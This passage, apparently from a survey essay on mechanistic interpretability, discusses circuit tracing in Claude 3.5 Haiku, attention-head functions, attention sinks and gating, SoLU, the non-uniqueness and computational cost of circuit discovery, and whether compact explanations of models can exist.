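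Later work filled some of these gaps. In the original explanation, the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs found that the heads instead pass on whether a name comes before or after "and". In the test sentences, the first name always comes before "and", so the two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced the features that these heads use to communicate and found redundant paths that earlier work had missed.

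The circuit explains one behaviour on one kind of sentence, and even on those sentences GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### Tracing a production model

Finding 26 heads by hand took a lot of work, and larger models have thousands of heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a more automatic method. They train a transcoder to stand in for the feed-forward layers, run it on one prompt, and draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the connections show how much each feature contributes to later ones. Extra nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The graph is a hypothesis, which researchers then test by changing the features in the original model.

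In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, using 30 million features. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from the Oakland prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

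In another test, the model had to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "habit". In 25 other poems, activating the features for a chosen word at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it. How often it does so is less clear, because the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

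The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated a description of the usual school method of carrying the 1.

The same feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. One journal's publication year is its volume number plus 1959, and in a citation of volume 36, the feature helped Haiku predict "1995". Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to "1998", which fits the explanation because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, but Haiku seems to do it with a learned table instead of a rotation. Other models may differ, since Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni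 and Tegmark that found the circle method in large language models.

These examples are selected successes: the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because the method holds features before a chosen layer at set values, which makes certain effects match the graph automatically. Changes in the model's answer, like the switch to "Sacramento", are much better evidence.

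### Explaining where a head attends

The first attribution graphs left out how the model computes its attention patterns. A connection between two features should have a fixed strength, but the softmax makes a head's output depend on all the tokens. The method therefore takes the attention weights from the original model and treats them as constants. This turns each head into a linear map from one position to another, but the graph can't explain why the head attended where it did.

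On many prompts, we need to explain how the model found the relevant information. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how the model found it.

Kamath and colleagues added the missing half by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. They also had to work out which heads carry each connection. In the first graphs, a connection could pass through heads in several layers. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping any layer, there are about 39 million routes through five layers. They avoided this by placing SAE features after every layer, so that each connection crosses only one. If a feature with strength $f$ and direction $d$ at token $s$ influences a feature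 with strength $g$ and direction $d'$ at token $t$, head $i$ contributes

$$\alpha^{(i)}_{ts}\; f g \left(d\,W_i^{OV} d'^{\top}\right).$$

The drawback is that connections through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found the same two steps as in small models, but with features in place of exact tokens. Earlier heads attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" because "Sally" had features for a first name and "Aunt" had features for a title before a name. These heads marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Later heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the later heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

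The method also revealed a mechanism that Kamath and colleagues hadn't expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that the model used the more obvious algorithm of working out a banana's colour and comparing it with the one in the question. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Other researchers had recently found similar heads in open-source models.

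How much a head attends to one token also depends on its scores for the other tokens, so researchers still have to look for important competing tokens by hand.

### The same heads on ordinary text

A head that performs one step on a chosen prompt may do something else on most text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads across a wide range of text and applied it to the same Haiku model. They found that some induction heads match on quite abstract properties. One attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the keys and queries matched on the "ee" sound. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head's would.

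Another head had three unrelated functions. It measured the width of a line of text, as earlier work had shown, and it also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The three kinds of activity formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. When linking year tokens, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, an unexplained limit on even this simple-looking function.

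A head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions showed the opposite pattern. On other text it also picked out a speaker in a dialogue or a sentiment label, which suggests that in each case it finds the relevant item and copies it. Luger and colleagues lean towards this view but don't have a description precise enough to test.

They understood a fourth head better in controlled sentences than in ordinary text. In 98% of 185 sentences listing five cities supposedly in one country, the head attended from the country to the one foreign city more than to any of the others. The QK circuit produces this pattern by reversing the similarity between countries and their own cities. Their vectors in the residual stream have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the head's projections turn this into −0.47 between queries and keys. For cities in other countries the similarity is near zero,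 so they receive more attention. In ordinary text the head behaved much less consistently, partly because it sometimes responded to features that earlier heads had written onto unrelated tokens.

These cases bear on head width. If most jobs need only a few directions for matching, a head of width 128 has room for several jobs, as the line-width head did. Luger and colleagues think that most jobs might fit in two to six dimensions, but that some, perhaps including answer selection, might need nearly the full width. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) likewise splits the QK products of language models into interpretable low-rank parts. Nobody has yet measured how the jobs in a whole model are distributed. Such a measurement could provide a justification for head width based on what models compute.

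### Redundancy and joint work

Several heads often do the same job, and some, such as the backup name movers, start doing it only when others stop. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the copying. When they held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed so that these heads couldn't compensate, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

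A trained model can also depend on heads that carry redundant information. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained one-layer models with 16 heads of width 2 to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Linear classifiers fitted separately to each head's output were more than 98% accurate for about half the heads and close to chance for about 40%. Yet the model's own output layer almost always performed at chance with only one head, and it needed all 16 for perfect accuracy. Most heads favoured one answer whatever the input, and the model relied on the whole set to balance these biases.

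One head of width 1 is enough for this task in theory, but models rarely learn that solution in training. With an embedding dimension of 2, 300 models with a single such head produced about 5 perfect heads, while 100 models with 64 heads produced about 13. Zsámboki and colleagues emphasise that heads did better when trained alone, but a 64-head model was probably more likely to contain at least one perfect head, which fits the idea that spare heads help early in training.

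Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, studied spare capacity more directly. They trained two-layer models, with one head per layer and no position encoding, to sort 16 different numbers, which requires only one attention layer. Depending on the random starting weights, some models still worked perfectly without the second attention layer and others failed completely. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger than the first's raised the share of models that used both layers from 26% to 100%. A larger embedding dimension had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, every model used both layers at dimension 32, and none did at 80.

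Only the models that used both layers could sort much longer lists than they had trained on. Longer lists contain more numbers that are close together, and a single head had trouble telling these apart. In models that used both layers, the first layer often handled small gaps and narrowed the range that the second had to search, while the second handled larger gaps.

Spare heads behaved differently from spare layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models with two heads of width 64, each wide enough to sort alone. In every model, removing even the less important head destroyed most of the accuracy. Removable heads were more common in models with four or eight heads per layer. So a trained model can depend on a head that the task doesn't require, and neither ablation nor pruning can establish the minimum number of heads.

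The second head did help models sort lists longer than those in training. At an embedding dimension of 64, one-layer models with two heads of width 32 sorted these lists correctly, while models with a single head of width 64 failed. Both designs follow the standard split and have the same number of attention parameters. This is a point in favour of narrower heads, and testing only at the training length would have missed it. However, the result comes from one artificial task, and Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain how the two heads divide the work.

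## Design changes that came from studying mechanisms

Someone who understands how a trained model does something should be able to predict what a change to the architecture will do. People have done this for a few changes to transformers, but engineers had already made several of those changes, or similar ones, before anyone could explain why they worked.

### Smeared keys

A single layer can't normally form an induction head, because a head's score depends only on the attending token and the attended token, not on the one before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by giving each head one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, which mixes each key with the previous one:

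$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, "Dursley" in "Mrs Dursley" has the key that "Mrs" would have had, so a head searching for "Mrs" lands on "Dursley" in one step. The proof that one layer needs an enormous size for this task also stops working. It relies on Alice being able to score her own tokens without knowing Bob's, and a smeared key mixes the two.

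Olsson and colleagues expected that if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. If induction heads were only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The models behaved as if induction heads were the main source. The researchers had identified the mechanism before they made the change, and their prediction from it could have failed. However, smeared keys might also help with other things that depend on adjacent tokens, such as recognising two-word names, and the researchers draw only weak conclusions about large models.

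They meant smeared keys as an experiment, not an improvement. But *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) had already found a broader version through automated search. One of the two most useful changes from that search was a short convolution that mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the two tokens before it. The search did not use a theory of induction, but that theory later provided a plausible explanation for part of the result.

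### Recall tests and alternatives to attention

State-space models, like linear attention, process text while updating a fixed-size memory. Early versions predicted language worse than transformers did. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why with two small tests, induction and associative recall. In associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then "c", and has to answer "4". Existing state-space models did poorly on these tests, apparently because they couldn't store a recent token and compare it with later ones. Fu, Dao and colleagues therefore built a layer called H3 that shifts recent tokens forward and multiplies them with the current one. It solved both tests and came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on web text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers had a perplexity 1.0 points lower than the transformer's.

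Here a diagnosis did lead to a design, but the tests turned out to be too easy. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that models built from convolutions and gates could pass them and still have perplexity up to 2.1 points worse than attention models. About 82% of the gap came from tokens that complete a phrase already seen in the text. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a convolutional one with 1.4 billion. This doesn't establish the cause of the gap, since repeated phrases may differ from other text in more than one way. To investigate the cause, Arora and colleagues made a harder test with many lookups in one sequence. A fixed-size memory can hold only a limited number of pairs, while attention can look back at the tokens themselves. Adding sparse attention at positions chosen according to the input closed 97.4% of the gap.

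Short convolutions are now common in such models. Mamba, a state-space model, has one spanning four tokens in every layer. Hybrids are also common. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 69 linear layers and 24 layers with full attention. The recall results are a good reason to keep some full attention, but they don't determine how much. Efficiency concerns and trial and error could have led to the same ratio.

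### Heads with nothing to read

Attention heads in many language models put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one layer. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Models tend to give the first token a small value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

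*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax head needs an attention sink for one kind of task. The model has to output the average of the earlier tokens at a marked position and zero everywhere else. If the head gives an ordinary token substantial weight at an unmarked position, its value matrix has to shrink that token to almost nothing to output zero. The token then can't contribute to the average at the marked position. Because softmax weights must add up to 1, nearly all the weight at unmarked positions has to go to the first token. With a ReLU in place of the softmax, the weights needn't add up to 1, and trained models solved the task without a sink.

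Real heads can behave much like this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that fires sharply after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

If this explanation is right, a head with another way to output nothing shouldn't need a sink. Evan Miller proposed such a change in 2023, as Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, recounts. It adds 1 to the softmax's denominator:

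$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(\text{score}(t,s))}{1 + \sum_{s'} \exp(\text{score}(t,s'))}.$$

With 1 added to the softmax denominator, ten tokens that all score −6 get 2.4% of the attention weight between them instead of 100%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term for each head, which lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens" (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*). In a related experiment, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-2's heads an extra learned key and value to attend to, and most of the attention went there.

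The explanation came before the design change, and attention shifted as the explanation predicted, but the effect on performance is less impressive. In Wang's matched models, the learned term lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters, but by only 0.010 ± 0.008 nats at 350 million. The learned term may also replace only part of what a sink does. In gpt-oss it has no value vector, so *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that these models still use large activations at the first token as a kind of constant bias.

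### Why do gates help?

Reported gains from gated attention are larger. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the attending token's stream vector, so a gate near 0 suppresses the head's output. Qiu and colleagues compared many versions in their 15-billion-parameter model, training each on 400 billion tokens.

| Change | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
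|---|---|---|
| None (32 query heads) | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each number of each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Output gates shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on values instead of outputs | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Output gate that can't close below one half | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Output gate with fixed values | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| 48 query heads, no gate | 5.953 | not reported |

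The best gate almost eliminates the attention sink, but this can't be the main reason it improves perplexity. Gating the values gives 78% of the improvement and leaves a sizeable sink. The gate whose output can't fall below one half gives almost half the improvement and leaves the sink almost unchanged.

Qiu and colleagues developed their explanation from these comparisons, after seeing the gains. They attribute the gains to two effects of gating. A gate between a head's value and output matrices makes its low-rank OV circuit nonlinear, and the best gates are mostly close to zero and depend on the attending token, which lets a head discard information irrelevant to that token. They also cite Bondarenko and colleagues, who added gates in 2023 to help heads do nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues did identify the mechanism before adding gates, but they wanted to remove extreme activations that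 make models hard to compress.

Wang has another explanation, based on superposition. A value vector carries interference from features the head doesn't need, and averaging carries that interference into the head's output. A gate computed from the value vector can reduce such a token's contribution. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each and gates of 1 and 0.2. The result is the same as giving them weights of 0.83 and 0.17 and multiplying the output by 0.6, so the gate changes the tokens' relative weights and also shrinks the head's output.

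To measure filtering separately, Wang added value gates to models that already had the learned sink term. The extra improvement was at most 0.004 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.008 to 0.009 at 350 million. Wang concludes that, at the larger size, filtering matters as much as being able to do nothing. That may be true, but with three runs per variant, the sink term's contribution at that size could be anywhere from about zero to 0.02 nats.

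Gates also make training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates diverged, while the gated version trained well. This may be because the gate cut the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. The evidence fits all of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

The size of the benefit also varies. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with the parameter count held constant, gating lowered perplexity only from 6.18 to 6.13. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token. Gates reduced this ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%, but perplexity only fell from 10.1 to 10.0, so sinks seem to do almost no harm to ordinary prediction.

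Gating helped most with long contexts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of a gated and an ungated model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position encoding. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 on a retrieval benchmark and the ungated model scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal (79.8 and 79.5). Qiu and colleagues suspect that attention sinks adapt badly when the position encoding changes, but they have no rigorous theory to explain this.

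The conference version of the gated-attention paper reports that the Qwen3-Next models use the output gate. Kimi K3's full-attention layers also have one, but according to Rizwan and colleagues, nobody has published sink measurements for that model's million-token context. They did not reproduce gating's published effect in their own models, but those have only about a million parameters each, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

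### Are sinks useful?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much a model's heads mix tokens. Deep models need this limit because repeated averaging makes tokens alike, and a head that attends to the first token mixes almost nothing. They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start-of-text marker that serves as the sink.

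Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and with longer training contexts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and became common with longer contexts.

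The removal test probably deserves little weight, because taking the marker away from a model that always had it in training is a drastic change. In one of the paper's small models, it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The test shows that the model relies on its sink, but not that a model without one would mix too much.

The evidence on context length is mixed too. Sun and colleagues found similar sink ratios (42 to 46%) with maximum training lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. When they trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the ratio fell to 13%, and at positions 2,048 to 4,096 it fell to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. These results are hard to reconcile with a theory that long contexts create the need for sinks, though Sun and colleagues' models were about 60 times larger than the ones Barbero and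 colleagues trained.

Over-mixing would explain why heads benefit from a way to do nothing, so the two ideas are compatible. A closed gate prevents mixing just as a sink does, so the success of gates can't settle the question.

Detailed circuit tracing has played little part in any of these remedies. The sink terms came from a property of the softmax that is visible in its formula. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that GPT-2 builds its sink from three parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's processing of the position encoding, and matching structure in the key matrices. When they gave the first token the second position's encoding, attention on it fell from 56% to 1.7%. But other architectures that lack at least one of these parts still have sinks, so a remedy aimed at this circuit might not work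 elsewhere.

### An activation function for clearer neurons

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) changed the architecture to make models easier to interpret. If neurons seem to mix meanings because the model spreads each feature over several of them, an activation function that discourages spreading should give cleaner neurons. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over the whole layer:

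$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same Euclidean length. SoLU barely changes the first, giving (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The prediction appeared to hold. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which people quickly found a plausible meaning rose from about 35% to 60%. But the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding an extra normalisation step after SoLU restored performance, probably in part by undoing SoLU's intended effect. When no neuron is strongly active, normalisation scales the small values back up, so a feature spread over many neurons can still pass through. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features clearer while hiding others more deeply.

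With SoLU, the mechanism came before the design, and superposition would predict the loss of performance. The gain in clarity could come from how people judge neurons, since they usually look at the examples that activate a neuron most, and SoLU exaggerates strong activations. Large language models have mostly kept other activation functions, and Cammarata's later audits suggest that many of their neurons make sense anyway.

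### The dimensions that circuits haven't set

Research on mechanisms has led developers to add gates, sink terms and short convolutions to transformer layers, but they still choose the sizes of those layers in other ways. No study seems to have used circuits found in a trained model to choose head count, head width or embedding dimension, and the research has not determined depth or feed-forward width either.

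Sun and colleagues come closest for heads. From the geometry of queries and keys in trained models, they argued that a head can form a sink only if it has room to keep the first token's key apart from the others. Wider heads should therefore form more sinks. They tested this in 7-billion-parameter models, keeping the total width at 4,096:

| Heads × width | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
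| 512 × 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% |
| 256 × 16 | 10.4 | 30.8% |
| 128 × 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 10.2 | 44.1% |
| 32 × 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 16 × 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% |

The sink ratio rises with head width, as they expected, and perplexity improves until the heads are 128 dimensions wide. Perplexity may improve because heads need this width to switch themselves off, but wide heads are also better at matching tokens, which could explain the improvement too. Training the same six shapes with gates would help to separate these explanations. If narrow heads caught up once they had gates, the need for a sink would be one reason to use wide heads, and gates would remove it with little extra compute.

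Qiu and colleagues' results already suggest something similar about head count. Adding sixteen query heads added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity by 0.07, while adding one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity by 0.23.

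## What mechanistic interpretability cannot yet establish

Researchers who find a circuit in a trained model often take it to be the way the model does the task. That assumes no other circuit would have passed the same tests. A toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how the assumption can fail. Six components each compute something from two input bits, and the model combines their outputs by XOR, written ⊕:

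| Component | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | 0 |

Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the model outputs $x_2$. The component $v_1$ alone gives the same output. So do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no components and suggest different algorithms, since the first copies $x_2$ and the second computes it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 match the model on every input, and five of those are minimal, meaning they contain no smaller subset that also works.

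### Many circuits in one model

Trained networks can also have more than one valid explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions. A single network could have several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

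In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task, completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. Each circuit is a set of connections that carry one component's output to another's input. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the repeated one on 100% of prompts. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits found this way.

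Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many separate mechanisms for the task, but some of their results suggest that the circuits are less independent than this. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits also score over 90% by themselves, and just three of them score 86.7%.

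They reply that even these three aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. When they treated the two orders in which the names can appear as separate tasks, they found good circuits that used none of the three.

The three-connection circuit probably relies on one name appearing more often than the other. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward layer to the values of one head, and from there to the output. None of its connections reach the head's queries or keys, so the head has to attend equally to every position. The original study of this task classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In a sentence with two mentions of "John" and one of "Mary", it would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. This would explain the circuit's good performance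 without showing how the full model chooses a name.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer the best defence of circuit research. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger, but the models did not seem to have a special mechanism for them. Connections found only with words of one frequency also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the words were equally common.

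As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The same tests detected that difference. So the copying circuits seem to share one mechanism and to vary only because of the search method. The tests could miss accuracy differences of about one or two percentage points, and they didn't examine specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component.

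*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations at every layer as well as its output. This would exclude many invented explanations, but both circuits in the XOR example would still pass, because their components do compute the intermediate values that each explanation requires. A full account of that model has to include all six components and how they cancel, so no small circuit can provide one.

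### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers could agree to always prefer the smallest circuit, which is $v_1$ in the XOR example. But they can't find it in a real model by testing every subset of components, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that one form of circuit discovery is NP-hard. The task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole feed-forward network on one input. Unless P = NP, the time needed in the worst case grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. For many circuit discovery problems, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximately correct answer.

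Greedy search, a common shortcut, removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the output unchanged. In the XOR example, only $v_6$ can be removed first. Removing any one of the remaining five components then changes the output, so the search stops with five when one would have been enough. Removing two at once would have worked, but the number of combinations to try grows quickly.

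Weaker goals require much less computation. A quasi-minimal circuit works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it, though it may also contain useless ones. To find one, we can put the components in any order and remove more and more of them from the front. The circuit works with nothing removed and fails with everything removed, so at some point a single removal must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about $\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ components, or 19 for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Hadad and colleagues show that going back over the components until none can be removed on its own without breaking the circuit can take on the order of $n^2$ tests, which is about 94 billion for the same model.

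These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be far easier to analyze than the networks in the proofs. People solve many NP-hard problems well enough with heuristics, and an explanation doesn't have to be the smallest one to be true. In the copying experiment, a greedy method called ACDC found circuits that kept 79 to 99% of the models' accuracy. Among the circuits used to set the method's threshold, the one for the 1.4-billion-parameter model had the smallest share of its model's connections, at 2.6%.

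But heuristics differ greatly in how much accuracy their circuits keep. In the models above 160 million parameters, a faster method that ranks connections by their gradients found circuits of the same size that kept only 2 to 15% of the accuracy. Extracting all 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the largest model was tiny by current standards.

Worst cases matter more to someone who wants a guarantee. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. Circuits chosen by testing samples could stop agreeing with the model after tiny changes to the input. So far, the proofs cover only standard vision models from the verification literature, which are much smaller than language models.

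### How much an explanation leaves out

To measure completeness, researchers usually keep only the explained part of a model and test how much performance remains. The result depends heavily on which connections they keep. A head can send its output to hundreds of later components, and a circuit may include just one of these connections, but many studies keep all of the head's outgoing connections when they test the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it is when only the connections it includes are kept.

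The choice of prompts matters too. In work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, GPT-2's name-completion circuit failed on some harmless variations of the task. A circuit can therefore account for most of a model's performance on a test set without being a good account of the behaviour the test set was meant to represent.

A few per cent of unexplained loss can also represent a lot of ability. In one of the neuron studies, loss rose by 2.9%, about as much as it would if a model lost nearly a third of its parameters, according to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling formula. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from other models. Attribution graphs at least show where their explanations are incomplete.

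No science explains everything about its subject, and an explanation can be useful without being complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right precision depends on the purpose. Crude steering of a model may need only a rough account, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a very exact one. They endorse Vaintrob's maxim that a network can be interpreted only at a chosen precision. This is a good answer to a general demand for completeness, but researchers still have the harder job of stating how much error they can accept for each purpose and showing that their explanations stay below that limit.

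### Does a short explanation exist?

Better methods might reduce unexplained error, but the resulting explanation could be too long for anyone to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. A paragraph-long explanation would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If it still captured the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could probably have been made far smaller. A summary of the main patterns is possible, but it would lose the edge cases, where the risks often arise.

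Part of this argument is indisputable, because a model that has memorised a billion unrelated facts has no complete description shorter than the facts themselves. But an explanation of how a model works doesn't have to list every fact it has memorised. One sentence can explain how to look up a word in a thousand-page dictionary. Similarly, a few lines of trigonometry describe the circle algorithm for addition modulo 113, which works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the explanation of induction heads applies even to sequences that no one has written yet.

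The dispute is therefore about how much of a language model consists of general rules applied to stored facts, and how much of special cases that each need their own explanation. The evidence is mixed. Induction is a general rule, but the attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the tokens of a year does so strongly only for certain years, and the reason is unknown.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes the opposing case. Its main evidence is that researchers keep finding compact structure, such as a species' place on the tree of life in the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists have also made great progress on complex systems despite imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can read every activation exactly and repeat any experiment. By the post's estimate, fewer than 150 people were working on the problem full time. These are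 good reasons to expect further discoveries, but they don't answer the objection about length, because being able to read a terabyte of numbers exactly doesn't reduce how many there are.

Goodfire also expects language models to automate much of the work. An AI system could read an explanation that is too long for people, but people would then depend on its summary, which would again have to leave out most of the edge cases.

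Interpretability depends on a premise that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligent system, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect a model's behaviour but could never be translated into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they haven't yet defined which systems count as suitable. They say that a convincing case against even the weak form should lead researchers to consider changing direction.

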